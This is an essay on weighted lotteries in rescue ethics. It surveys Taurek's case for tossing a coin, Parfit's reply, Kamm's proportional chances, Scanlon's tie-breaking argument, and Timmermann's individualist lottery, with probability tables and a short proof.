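# Weighted lotteries: should larger groups or stronger claims get bigger chances?

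## One person against five, and Taurek's case for tossing a coin

A weighted lottery is a way to decide whom to help when not everyone can be helped. Every person or group gets some chance, and larger groups or people with stronger claims get a bigger one. Philosophers have developed the idea mostly through imagined rescues, where they can vary the number of people on each side and keep everything else the same.

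In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek gave the debate its standard case, which he took from Philippa Foot. Someone owns a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth of it each. The owner doesn't know any of the six, has promised them nothing, and has no reason to think that any of them is about to discover a cure or negotiate a peace. The question is who should get the drug.

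Most people say we should save the five. Taurek said he would toss a coin, even if there were fifty people instead of five.

The numbers problem is the question of whether a rescuer who cannot save both of two groups must, other things equal, save the larger. A later paper, *Don’t Count on Taurek*, lists what "other things equal" requires: everyone faces the same harm, helping requires little or no sacrifice from the rescuer, nobody belongs to both groups, and the rescuer has no private reason to favour either. Taurek knew that overlapping groups would be a problem for his view and set them aside in a footnote.

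Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, names the three most common answers: save the greater number, hold an equal-chance lottery, or hold a weighted one. Since the drug will save either David or the five, each answer sets a chance *p* that the five get it and a chance 1 − *p* that David does.

| Procedure | Chance for each of the five (*p*) | David's chance (1 − *p*) |
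|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 100% | 0 |
| Equal-chance lottery (a coin) | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional lottery (the simplest weighted one) | 5/6, about 83% | 1/6, about 17% |

Tossing a coin is the only procedure that gives all six people the same chance. It also maximizes the lowest chance anyone has. The proportional lottery gives each group a chance equal to its share of the people involved. On average, both the coin and the proportional lottery save fewer people than going straight to the five.

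How *p* should be set depends on what the owner owes each of the six. In this literature, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because the giver owes it to that person. If David's recovery would delight his neighbours, that may be a reason to cure him, but it adds nothing to his claim. Claims vary in strength, and most writers take all six here to be equal. Taurek used the word more narrowly, for an entitlement to the drug, and held that none of the strangers had one. Aggregation means combining different people's losses or claims into one total and weighing it against another, as when somebody weighs five deaths against one.

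Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, separate two kinds of fairness. Comparative fairness concerns how a procedure treats people's claims relative to one another, and absolute fairness concerns how many claims it satisfies in total. Saving the five outright does as well as possible on absolute fairness but leaves David with no chance, whereas a weighted lottery tries to achieve some of each. In a proportional lottery, David has one chance in six and each of the others has five in six, but each person adds the same sixth to their own group's odds. Tank and colleagues take this equal influence on the draw to be the central demand of comparative fairness when claims are equally strong. Treating people equally can therefore mean giving them equal chances, as the coin does, or equal influence on the chances, as the proportional lottery does.

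The case for the toss also depends on whether one judges it before or after the coin lands. Beforehand (ex ante), David and the others have equal chances. Afterwards (ex post), one side gets the whole benefit and the other gets none, just as if the owner had picked. Someone who judges only by the result will see little in the toss except a risk of losing five people instead of one, while someone who judges by the chances beforehand will see that the toss gave David a chance of being saved, which he would not have had if the owner had simply saved the five.

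### Why five deaths might not be worse than one

Taurek wanted to refute the following argument. Five deaths are worse than one. Someone who can prevent only one of two bad things must prevent the worse one. So the owner of the drug must give it to the five.

Taurek then supposed that David is someone the owner knows and likes. Many people think that the owner may then save David, but this is hard to explain if the owner would otherwise have a duty to save the five. Liking David does not make his death a worse event. It does not create a duty to save him either, because then the owner would *have* to save him, and most people do not want to go that far. The story adds only a preference, and preferences do not normally cancel duties this serious. If the five had a contract for the drug, or were soldiers with the owner as their army doctor, nobody would think that fondness for David removed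 the owner's duty to them. Taurek concluded that there was no duty to save the five in the first place. Spiegel (2025), in *The Possibility of a General Theory of Normativity*, presents the argument as a reductio. It starts from the assumption that one may not save one person in place of five, then adds that one may save a friend and that friendship brings no special requirement with it. These claims conflict, so the assumption must be rejected.

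Taurek also considered a case in which the drug belongs to David, and he had no doubt that David may keep it. If someone told David that it would be far worse for the five to die than for him to die, he could ask "Worse for whom?", since each outcome is worse for those who die in it. David wrongs nobody by taking his own medicine, and the five would be murderers if they killed him for it. Taurek then argued that if David may choose the outcome that is best for him, a third party with no special obligations may take David's side and choose it too. The drug's owner in the original case is such a third party.

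That move from David to the third party is, I think most readers would agree, the weakest in the paper.

Most people think that a person may keep their own arm rather than save a stranger's life. Taurek accepted that, by his principle, a bystander may then save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. He allowed that if the gap between the two losses were large enough, he would prevent the larger one, but he was inclined to think that in those cases the person facing the smaller loss ought to prefer this too.

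Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that the permission is agent-relative, meaning that it refers back to the person who has it. David may give priority to *himself*, but a bystander who saves David is not saving himself, so David's permission does not extend to him. Parfit could think of nobody else who believed both that we may favour ourselves and that such permissions are open to everyone alike, and he pointed out that Taurek never defended the combination. The story about the friend is not much stronger. We can deny that the owner may prefer David if David is a mere acquaintance. If the owner loves David, his death would be a terrible loss to the owner, which might remove a duty that a mere preference could not.

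Taurek's view of loss does not depend on any of this. If a fire threatened six objects of equal value, five in one room and one in another, anyone would fetch the five, since together they are worth five times as much to the person who values them. Taurek refused to think of people this way. The loss of a man's arm matters to Taurek because the man will miss it. He cares about the loss *to* the individual, and hardly at all about the loss *of* the individual as a valuable item. David and the five would each lose their own life, and none of the five loses more because four others die too. Whoever is saved, no one suffers a loss greater than one death. Similarly, many people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine that anyone suffers.

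Parfit asked what Taurek found hard to understand about a "sum of suffering". One person who has fifty headaches suffers more than a person who has one, and might sensibly prefer a single migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, and the headaches are about as bad, there is about as much suffering as before, and the phrase still means the same thing. So Taurek's claim should be read as a moral one, that a harm to one person is just as bad as the same harm to each of a million people. Few people will accept that when it is stated plainly. Its appeal comes from a more attractive thought, that we should spare one person agony before we spare any number of people a slight pain. But Parfit showed that we can accept this thought and still count five deaths for more than one. Perhaps we should give priority to whoever would be worst off, or perhaps the urgency of a claim does not always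 depend on how bad the outcome would be.

Taurek also questioned the word "worse" itself. He could say what would be worse for David, for the five, or for the people who love them, but he had no satisfactory account of what it would mean for five deaths to be worse, full stop. He also argued that they are not. He held that preferring the worse outcome is a moral shortcoming, and that David shows no such shortcoming in preferring to live while the five die, so the outcome David prefers cannot be the worse one. Parfit rejected the first premise because a person can blamelessly prefer the worse outcome when the better one would demand too great a sacrifice. If no outcome is ever simply worse than another, and if only the worse outcome gives us a reason to prevent it, then we also face the unwelcome conclusion that we have no reason to prevent even what is worse for everybody.

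Annette Dufner and Bettina Schöne-Seifert argued in 2019 that some values are person-neutral and can add up across people. Spiegel objects that they never explain how such a value arises, or what it is over and above the values that individuals hold, and calls for a robust, even scientific, theory of it. That seems too much to ask, since people can correctly judge that a famine with many deaths is a greater disaster than an earthquake with few without having a theory of group values. Spiegel has a better point in asking how such a judgement, even if true, justifies a decision about whom to help.

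### What the coin is for

Taurek's negative claim is that the size of a group is, in itself, no reason to save it. This doesn't yet support tossing a coin, because it leaves the owner free to save David or the five without a toss. His case for the coin depends on a further claim about equal concern. An owner who cares equally about six strangers, and has no ground for preferring either outcome, will be inclined to give each of them the same chance. Taurek wrote that tossing a coin would seem to "best express my equal concern and respect for each person".

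Doggett (2014) argues in *What Would Taurek Do?* that Taurek did not say the owner *must* toss the coin, though many philosophers, including Michael Otsuka, Kenneth Walden and Ben Bradley, report him as saying so. Taurek wrote about what he would do, and in nearby passages he distinguished this from what anyone ought to do. None of his arguments concludes that there is a duty to toss. His story about the friend even suggests the opposite, because an owner who may simply give the drug to David doesn't need a coin. Doggett also repeats an account from Frances Kamm, another philosopher in this debate, who heard from Taurek that his interest in the question began with a conflict among his own children. A parent in that position could toss a coin or could just as well play eeny-meeny-miney-moe, but would wrong the children by choosing on some invidious ground, such as which of them is the cleverest.

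In 2013, Lang and Lawlor gave the usual reading, that Taurek requires equal chances, but in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* (2016) they concluded that he argued for something weaker. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads him as permitting either rescue and as holding that tossing a coin best expresses equal concern, but is not obligatory or even morally better. The text supports these readings, since Taurek's question "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" sounds more like a suggestion than a statement of duty.

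On the permissive reading, David has no complaint if the owner gives the drug to the five without a toss. Anyone who thinks he does needs a further argument about what a chance is worth to someone who goes on to lose, and Taurek did not provide one.

Parfit accepted that an equal chance has some weight, but disagreed with Taurek about how much. If we can save only one of two strangers, he wrote, tossing a coin loses nothing and gains something. If the choice is between one stranger's life and another's arm, a toss would still gain something, since it would give the second stranger a chance, but the life outweighs it. He thought there was likewise a case for tossing a coin between David and the five, but that the five lives outweigh it. David's death would be undeserved, and in a way unfair, but this is the unfairness of bad luck, and Parfit did not think we could abolish bad luck by making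 more depend on luck.

### Whether equality favours either side

Taurek ended his paper by suggesting that a policy of saving the larger group no more reflects an equal concern for each person's survival than a policy of saving people in order of IQ. Parfit ended his reply by arguing that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

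Both men appeal to equality, but Muñoz argues that it helps neither of them. The argument draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Suppose Al, Bob and Cait vote on a holiday. Al prefers the Alps, and the other two prefer the beach. Under majority rule they go to the beach, as they would if any other two of them had preferred it. Theorists call this property anonymity, meaning that the result never changes just because different people hold the same set of preferences. A rule that always gives Al his way is not anonymous. Anonymity is a good test of whether a voting rule treats voters as equals, and saving the greater number passes the corresponding test in ethics.

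Taurek's view also counts each person for one, but it differs over how each person counts. It resembles unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if every voter prefers it, so any voter, whoever they are, can block any change. In a rescue, likewise, no group, however large, can outvote one person who has as much to lose, and so the owner has no duty to save the larger group.

Majority rule, unlike unanimity rule, is responsive, meaning that if the votes are tied and one voter changes sides, the tie is broken. Responsiveness underlies Kamm and T. M. Scanlon's complaint that Taurek's procedure ignores the extra person on the larger side. Muñoz finds responsiveness plausible but denies that it is part of equality. Under a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, for example, a vote of three to two has no winner, and there is still none if one of the three switches, yet nobody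 supposes that this rule treats some voters as inferior.

Kamm has another argument that doesn't rely on voting. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, since it is better for Cait and no worse for anyone else. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al. Therefore saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Al. This argument looks hard to resist, and it never adds one person's loss to another's. Muñoz replies that Taurek should reject the second step. Bob's survival and Al's survival may be on a par, which means that neither is better but they are not interchangeable, because they are good in different ways. Similarly, someone torn between a job in the arts and a job in business may stay torn when one of them offers five dollars more a week. If lives are on a par in this sense, then saving Bob and Cait need not be better than saving Al.

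Nien-Hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman made a different argument in 2006, that saving five of six people comes closer to an equal distribution than saving one. Muñoz notes that this depends on how we measure equality. If we count the gaps between pairs of people, there are five either way, because one person ends up either above or below the other five. The argument really relies on a duty to spread help as broadly as possible, and one can believe that people matter equally without accepting that duty.

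Muñoz argues persuasively, against Parfit's closing line, that "each counts for one" entails neither "more count for more" nor its opposite. But this result is limited, because two rules can both treat people as equals while one is much better for rescues. Muñoz finds Taurek's view extreme and close to incredible, and does not recommend it. The paper ends with a conjecture that no argument from neutral premises will settle whether the numbers count.

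### Choosing before anyone knows who is where

One candidate for such an argument starts from Taurek's example of a volcanic island with many people at the north end, a handful in the south, and a Coast Guard captain midway between them with the only ship. It seems absurd for the captain to toss a coin. Taurek conceded that the captain may have a duty to sail north, but he traced that duty to an agreement. If the islanders bought the ship together, and none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, each could accept a policy of saving the larger number simply because it gives each the best chance of being saved, without agreeing that many deaths are worse than few.

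The concession has a limit, because if most people live in the north and the southerners know it, the policy offers the southerners less for the same money. Taurek thought they might fairly hold out for lower premiums or a more equal policy. Parfit's simpler remedy for this sort of unfairness was that if David pays into a rescue service that will always prefer the five, the five should pay David's share.

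*Save the Five*, a guest post by Barnett (2021) on a philosophy blog, and a longer paper with the same title press the case where nobody knows who is in which group. Six people are numbered from 1 to 6. A die roll has sent the person whose number came up to a small island and the other five to a big one. The rescuer has not seen the result and must send the ship now. Sending it to the big island gives each person a 5/6 chance of rescue, while sending it to the small island gives each person a 1/6 chance. The chances are equal either way, so an admirer of Taurek who wants equal chances has nothing to object to.

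An admirer of Taurek might say that either island is still permissible. The longer paper responds by breaking the choice into pieces. For each person separately, the rescuer picks either a plan that saves that person only if his or her number came up, a 1/6 chance, or a plan that saves that person only if it did not, a 5/6 chance. This makes 64 possible combinations for the six people. In any combination where somebody has the 1/6 plan, the rescuer could switch that person to the 5/6 plan without affecting anyone else. If we ought to improve one person's chance when this affects nobody else, the switch is obligatory, and the only permissible combination is the one in which all six have the 5/6 plan. That is the same as sending the ship to the big island. The argument never adds one person's loss to another's. One could reply that a duty which holds among 64 options may lapse when there are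 only two, but it would be odd if options that nobody wants could create a duty to save the five.

So Taurek's defenders do better to agree about the unseen die and say that things change once we know who is where. Barnett asks how much we have to know. Suppose we learn that the person on the small island comes second in an alphabetical list of the six. It is hard to believe that this obliges us to toss a coin, or frees us to save the one. Muñoz replied in the comments that every view on which some values can't be compared exactly has the same problem. It is just as unclear, for example, how much we must learn about two jobs before neither is better. Barnett answered that Taurek's view would then no longer apply to strangers, who were the people in Taurek's original case.

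This is a stronger challenge to Taurek than the appeal to equality, though it depends on the rescuer's ignorance. The person on the small island may know where he is. From his perspective, the ship's course gives him no chance, and he may not care that, for all the rescuer knew, he was probably somewhere else. The 64 combinations do not settle whether the rescuer owes him an answer that takes into account what he himself knows.

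Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, observed that people have typically argued as if they had to choose between numbers and equal chances. Lang and Lawlor later concluded that both matter. If they do, a weighted lottery that sets *p*, the five's chance of being saved, between 1/2 and 1 becomes a serious option.

People could also draw lots for control of an AI system they share. Should the chances then depend on the size of each group, what each has contributed, how much the system affects them, or their equal standing as persons?

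## Why an added person should change the odds: Kamm's proportional chances and Scanlon's reply

Suppose a rescuer can save A or B but not both, and is about to toss a coin. Then the rescuer notices C, who could be saved along with B. Taurek would still toss the coin, giving A and B each a one-in-two chance, just as if C were not in danger.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon both think this gives C a complaint. Kamm writes that letting an additional person make no difference to what we do seems to "deny the equal significance of each person". Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), judges a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and he thinks C could reject Taurek's. When A alone is in danger, the rescuer must save A. When B is in danger too, the rescuer may save either. A and B each affect what the rescuer may do, but C's arrival does not. Walden (2014) makes the same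 complaint in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, saying that a coin toss between two islands shows equal respect to the islands rather than to the people on them.

At most, this shows that C has to count for something. For Kamm and Scanlon, C's presence decides the case, so the rescuer must save B and C, whereas in a weighted lottery it only raises their chance of being saved.

### Letting C break the tie

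B's need balances A's because it turns the rescuer's duty to save A into a choice between A and B. Scanlon reasoned that if a need of that strength can balance another, C's equally strong need must be able to break the tie. In Kamm's version, the rescuer pairs each person on one side with one person on the other, and the people left over in the larger group are the reason to save that group. In Taurek's case, David is paired with one of the five, and the other four are the reason to save the five.

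Kamm and Scanlon wanted an argument that someone who rejects aggregation could accept, and their rescuer never adds up two deaths and compares the total with one. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that the argument still combines claims. Taken one at a time, A and C are as evenly matched as A and B. C tips the balance only together with B, so the argument appeals to the claim of a group, while Scanlon's theory allows only the complaints of individuals. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, reexamined the argument in light of this criticism. Scanlon had doubts too, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes his 2002 remark that the part of the book on this question seemed to him the "least satisfactory".

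Balancing is also a metaphor, and its literal meaning is unclear. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, considers several answers. If balancing is a procedure rescuers must follow, then almost every doctor who simply counted people and treated the larger group did something wrong, which is hard to believe. If A's need cancels B's and leaves only C's, then the rescuer no longer has any reason to save B once C arrives, despite having a strong one before. The most natural answer is that the reasons to save B and C add up and together outweigh the reason to save A.

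Doggett tests that answer with a case called Finger. Fred and George will die without a medicine, and there is only enough to save one. George needs slightly less than Fred, and the leftover medicine would save Helga's finger. If reasons simply add up, the rescuer must save George. Yet Doggett, Kamm and Scanlon believe the rescuer may save Fred. Kamm's explanation is that taking away Fred's chance to live for so small a gain would fail to respect him. Doggett replies that George's claim already balances Fred's, just as B's balances A's, so it is hard to see why Fred may complain about Helga if A may not complain about C. One could answer that a life is a big enough loss to break the tie and a finger isn't, but Doggett suspects that we call a loss "big enough" only when we already think it breaks the tie.

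A better explanation may be what Fred would lose. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, discuss a similar case of Kamm's, in which a rescuer can save one person's life, or save another's and cure a third person's sore throat. If the sore throat decides, the first person loses the 50% chance of living that a coin toss would have given them, and no number of sore throats can outweigh that. But this depends on the size of the chance. When a rescuer can save only one of a great many people, a fair draw gives each of them very little chance of living, and it may then be disrespectful not to let the sore throat break the tie.

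We can apply the same reasoning to C. Letting C's presence decide the matter also takes away A's 50% chance of living, but C's whole life is at stake, which plausibly outweighs that chance. This is a better case for saving B and C than the image of the scales. But on this argument A still loses something when the rescuer goes straight to the larger group, and a weighted lottery lets A keep part of it.

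### Giving C a share of the odds

Kamm thinks balancing is fair to A, because A's interests have been weighed against those of an equal, but she does not think it is the only fair way to choose. *Morality, Mortality* (1993) describes three procedures for choosing between a larger and a smaller group, all of which she considers fair. One of them, her "procedure of proportional chances", gave weighted lotteries their usual form.

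With A on one side and B and C on the other, each person starts with an equal 1/3 share of the chances. B and C can be rescued together, so they pool their shares and get a 2/3 chance, while A keeps 1/3. Adding C therefore raises B's chance from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers A's from 1/2 to 1/3.

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, rejected Kamm's arguments for all three procedures. He argued that the only fair procedure is tossing a coin, which she does not recommend. He regards a chance as a partial substitute for a good that people cannot share, so people with equal claims should get equal chances, not a third for A and two thirds for B. Broome would still save the larger group without tossing a coin, because the greater good of saving five people instead of one is enough to override fairness.

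Kamm and Broome therefore agree that the rescuer should save the larger group, but they disagree about whether this is fair to A. Kamm thinks A has been treated fairly and has lost, while Broome thinks saving the larger group is unfair to A but still right. If Broome is right, the proportional lottery is less fair than the coin and saves fewer people, on average, than going straight to the larger group. Its defenders can answer that B and C have better chances than A only because they happen to be together, and that all three have the equal influence on the draw that Tank and colleagues ask for. Broome's objection would then concern the wrong kind of equality, but Kamm's followers still have to explain why A should care more about an equal influence on the draw than about an equal chance of being saved.

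### Who makes a difference

C's complaint against the coin is also a problem for saving the greater number. Suppose three people are on one rock and one person is on another. The rescuer heads for the three, and still does so when a second person joins the one, as if the newcomer were not there. Saunders and Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, both point this out. The newcomer seems to have a more serious grievance than C, since C at least got an even chance and the newcomer gets none.

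Adding a person to the larger group can also leave the rescuer's choice unchanged. If two against one becomes three against one, the rescuer would have saved the larger group anyway. The added person has less to complain about, since the rescuer will save them too.

| People on each side | Save the greater number | Coin | Proportional lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | Tie | 50/50 | 50/50 |
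| 2 against 1 | Save the two | 50/50 | 67/33 |
| 3 against 1 | Save the three | 50/50 | 75/25 |
| 3 against 2 | Save the three | 50/50 | 60/40 |

Only in the last column does every row differ from the one above it. Saunders gives a short proof that this always happens when one person joins either side. Let *n* be the number of people in danger and *k* the number in one of the two groups, with *k* smaller than *n*. That group's chance is *k*/*n*. If one more person joins it, its chance becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), and the claim is that this is larger:

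(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) > *k*/*n*

Multiplying both sides by *n*(*n* + 1) gives *nk* + *n* > *nk* + *k*. Subtracting *nk* from each side leaves *n* > *k*, which is true because the other group has at least one member. The proof doesn't depend on whether the group is the larger or the smaller one.

The increase is (*n* − *k*)/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is 1/6 when C joins B. It shrinks quickly as the groups grow. If a thousand people face one person and another joins the thousand, their chance rises by about one in a million. It would be odd to tell the newcomer that this tiny change is what shows respect for them, when their chance of about 99.9% of being rescued matters far more. A newcomer who joins the lone person instead almost doubles that side's chance, from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

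The effects of adding people can also cancel out. A proportional lottery gives 67/33 odds for both two against one and four against two, even though each of the three additional people would have changed the odds if they had arrived one at a time. Adams bases an objection on this feature. John, a swimmer, sees one person on the first rock and two on the second. He holds a proportional lottery, and the first rock wins. On his way there he notices a third person on the second rock, so he holds a new lottery with odds of 1/4 to 3/4, and the second rock wins. Then he notices one more person on each rock. That makes it two against four, so the odds in his original lottery were right.

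Adams thinks that the most plausible version of a proportional lottery requires John to respect that original result and swim back to the first rock. But a moment earlier he had to save the group on the second rock, and since then he has found only one more person on each side. If these two people matter equally, finding them might call for another draw, but it cannot by itself switch John's duty from one group to the other.

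The obvious solution is for John to draw again whenever he finds someone new. Adams replies that if it matters exactly who is in danger, and not just what proportion of them are on each rock, it is unclear why John should hold a proportional lottery instead of drawing one individual, as Jens Timmermann proposed. This reply is not very convincing, because the case for proportional chances was that everyone's presence should affect the odds. Three of the six people had no effect on John's first lottery, and its odds were right only by luck. Someone who accepts C's complaint therefore already has a reason to draw again.

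A more basic problem with C's complaint is that it's not clear what making a difference requires. Doggett argues that C does make a difference on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save C, and must save C if the boat goes to B. C may have no effect on where the boat goes, but unlike the sand on the beach, C affects who the rescuer has to take aboard. Kamm and Scanlon need this point too, because if Diane joins B and C, a rescuer who saves the greater number goes to the same island as before, and nobody concludes that Diane has been ignored.

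Otsuka (2006) also replied to the complaint in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, and Doggett cites that reply alongside an example of his own. Kamm would toss a coin between A and B. If one more person joined each of them, she would toss a coin again, but she would not say that the two newcomers count for nothing. So a procedure that stays the same when people are added does not necessarily ignore them.

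Scanlon might say that a person is counted if their presence would have changed the result in other circumstances. The second person on the smaller rock did not change the result of three against two, but could have if the groups had been closer in size. Saunders answers that Taurek can say the same about C. If B had not been there, C's presence would have obliged the rescuer to toss a coin instead of saving A. So if a hypothetical difference is enough, C's complaint against the coin toss fails. If an actual difference is required, both the coin toss and saving the greater number are ruled out, leaving only the proportional lottery.

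This is a good argument against anyone who uses C's complaint to move from tossing a coin to saving the greater number. But it supports the lottery only if people are entitled to make an actual difference, which is open to doubt. Muñoz denies that equality requires every vote to be able to break a tie. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) also questions the requirement, and concludes that non-consequentialists who must use chance should toss a coin, although a lottery among individuals arguably does better at letting each person make a difference. C might not care much about making a difference either, since, as Saunders concedes, C would rather be rescued for certain than affect a draw.

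### Scanlon's objection to reshuffling

Scanlon accepted that a weighted lottery gives weight to everyone's presence, so he needed a separate reason to reject it. He granted that people in a smaller group would be better off with a lottery, but thought it unreasonable of them to insist on one. He wrote that there is no reason "to reshuffle the moral deck" once the rescuer has taken every claim into account and found more on one side.

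Doggett concludes from this that the lottery responds to C in the wrong way. C is dying and the rescuer can easily help. That is a reason to save C, and it seems strange to treat it as a reason to improve C's odds in a draw. The rescuer has also given A's claim its full weight by balancing it against B's, so A cannot call the result unfair. This objection succeeds only if the balancing argument does. If balancing left out a chance of living that A has lost, then her claim has not had its full weight, and she can still ask for a draw.

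Saunders reads Scanlon's metaphor of reshuffling differently. A deck can be reshuffled only if it has been shuffled before, so perhaps Scanlon was assuming that chance had already decided who is in which group, and that a lottery would only repeat what chance had done.

Saunders makes the assumption explicit with a shipwreck. David and four other people are on a ship that breaks up in a storm. Four of them reach a lifeboat and David is left floating in the water, but it could as easily have been any of the others. Before the storm, then, each of the five had an 80% chance of ending up in the lifeboat, and so an 80% chance of rescue if rescuers always save the greater number.

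With a proportional lottery, there are two ways to survive. Someone can be in the lifeboat (0.8) when it wins the draw (0.8), or be in the water (0.2) when the person there wins (0.2). The total is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so everyone's chance falls from 80% to 68%. The chances are still equal, but because they are lower, all five would have voted against the lottery before they sailed.

Walden does the same calculation for two islands, one with three people on it and the other with two. In general, if a fraction *x* of the people end up in the larger group, and everyone is equally likely to be among them, saving the greater number gives each person a chance *x* of being saved. A proportional lottery gives each person a chance of *x*² + (1 − *x*)². The lottery therefore lowers everyone's chance by (1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1), which is more than zero whenever one group is larger and the other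 isn't empty. The last row below applies this rule to Taurek's six patients, assuming that chance decided which of them would need the whole drug.

| Each person's chance before anyone has a place | Save the greater number | Proportional lottery | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in the lifeboat, one in the water | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| Three on one island, two on the other | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| Five who need a fifth of the drug, one who needs all of it | 83% | 72% | 50% |

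In cases like these, Scanlon's objection is hard to answer. The lottery was supposed to be fair to the person in the smaller group, but he already had the same good chance as everyone else and would have chosen the policy that now leaves him in the water. He no longer has any chance, but the same is true of anyone who has just lost a coin toss, and we don't normally think the loser of a fair toss is entitled to another.

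In a variant of the story, David is a fisherman who regularly goes out alone, and the other four are pleasure trippers who only ever go to sea together. One day both boats get into trouble. If rescuers always save the greater number, the four are certain to be saved, and David knew before he left the harbour that he would not be saved in such a case. He could have been in the larger group only in the sense that he could have been somebody else. A proportional lottery would give him a 20% chance and cut theirs from 100% to 80%.

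Both stories have four people against one at the moment of rescue, so what happened earlier must explain why the lottery looks pointless in the shipwreck but not in the fisherman's case. In the shipwreck, saving the greater number was the best policy for each of the five. In the fisherman's case, it is the best policy for four of them and the worst for David, and nobody can justify it to him by pointing to an 80% chance that he never had. So Scanlon's objection, on Saunders's reading, is no reason to reject weighted lotteries in general, though this does not show that the rescuer owes David a lottery. A lottery would cut each of the four trippers' chances of rescue by a fifth, and someone who agrees with Broome may think that their lives matter more than David's grievance.

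Saunders also considers the reply that a society might have to choose one policy for accidents at sea, burning buildings and shortages of medicine. David is likely to be alone on the water, but he may be one of a crowd when a building catches fire, so over a lifetime he could do better if rescuers always save the larger group. Such a policy might also encourage people to use rescue services efficiently. And requiring rescuers to find out whether chance had put people where they were would lead to endless disputes. These are good reasons for a coastguard to save the greater number routinely, but they depend on David's bad odds at sea being offset elsewhere, which may never happen if he also lives alone, far from any town.

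Walden goes further and argues that we can always treat people's places as the result of a lottery, provided that we know nothing relevant about them. He calls this God's Lottery, although nobody needs to have held a lottery. In his example, a rescuer called Ranger Rick first hears in his office that there are three people on one island and two on the other. For all Rick knows, each of the five has a 3/5 chance of being on the larger island. Then he sees through his binoculars that a particular person is on the smaller one. In a sense, that person's chance of being on the larger island has dropped to zero, but Walden thinks Rick has learned nothing of moral importance, just as if he had learned that one of the people on the smaller island wears a blue hat.

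A coin toss and a shipwreck are both ordinary physical events, and if the world is deterministic, the outcome of each was settled in advance, so it would not help to object that only the coin is truly random. Walden concludes that saving the greater number, the proportional lottery and the coin are all equally fair, since each gives everyone an equal chance from some legitimate point of view. The number of lives then only has to break a tie, whereas Broome needed it to outweigh fairness. Walden admits that it would be just as fair to declare the people on the smaller island the winners of God's Lottery. This would give everyone a 2/5 chance, and the only reason against it is that fewer people would be saved.

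This is a persuasive account of Rick's castaways, and it resembles Barnett's argument about the unseen die. David, the fisherman, is a harder case. He knows no more than anyone else about how a tossed coin will land, but he knew he would be alone in his boat. Walden limits his argument to cases in which the rescuer has no such information, and says that real rescues will depend much more on their particulars. David's habit of fishing alone is one of those particulars. A rescuer who has never heard of him can still think of his position as bad luck, but if the rescuer also knows his habits, neither of them can honestly regard it as the result of a draw.

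## Drawing one person instead of a group: Timmermann's individualist lottery

In Kamm's proportional lottery, people the rescuer can save together pool their individual chances. Anyone who sided with Taurek may find this suspicious, because the rescuer is now adding up chances instead of deaths. Jens Timmermann sympathised with Taurek's objection to saving the greater number, and in *The individualist lottery* (2004) he proposed a procedure that gives the same odds without adding anything up.

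In Taurek's case, the owner of the drug spins a wheel with six equal segments, one for each patient. If David wins, he gets the whole supply. If one of the other five wins, she gets the fifth she needs. The remaining four fifths is too little for David but exactly enough for the other four, so the owner must give it to them. At sea, the rescuer draws one name, sails to that person, and takes aboard everyone else who is there, provided this leaves the winner no worse off. Random dictatorship, a voting rule that draws one voter and adopts that voter's first choice, has a similar structure.

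### How people can count when their numbers don't

Timmermann developed his lottery from an objection to Scanlon, who held that A's and B's claims balance each other and C's breaks the tie. Timmermann replied that A's claim doesn't go away because B has an equal one. He also thought that nobody could rely on an even chance if whoever happened to be left over might override it. Spiegel quotes his conclusion: "Equal claims call for arbitration, not for arbitrariness."

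The owner never compares five deaths with one. The wheel is spun to pick a single winner, and all six patients have the same chance because each has one segment of the same size, whatever group they belong to. The owner considers whom else to help only after the winner is picked, when nobody is competing any longer. If one of the five wins, David can't use what is left, and each of the winner's four companions has an ordinary claim to a dose that would otherwise go to waste.

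Each of the five still has a 5/6 chance of being rescued, because she has a 1/6 chance of winning and a 4/6 chance that one of her companions wins, while David has only his own 1/6. In general, a group of *k* people out of *n* is rescued whenever any member wins, so its chance is *k*/*n*, as in a proportional lottery. Adams quotes Timmermann's remark that the two lotteries are "practically, but not philosophically, equivalent". Tank and colleagues also find that the odds match as long as nobody belongs to more than one group (if somebody does, the rescuer may have to repeat the draw), although groups play no part in Timmermann's procedure.

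How much the philosophical difference matters depends on whether one objects to counting people when justifying a rule, when following it, or both. Zhang distinguishes the reasons that justify a rule from the instructions it gives. A rule that tells rescuers to count people might still be justified by what each individual could say for it. Someone who refuses to aggregate when justifying rules therefore need not refuse to count when following them. Timmermann keeps numbers out of both the justification and the instructions. The rescuer could follow his instructions without knowing how many people were on either side, as long as everyone was entered in the lottery. Similarly, a household of five is more likely to win a village raffle than someone who lives alone, but the organisers have not favoured large households and may not know who lives with whom.

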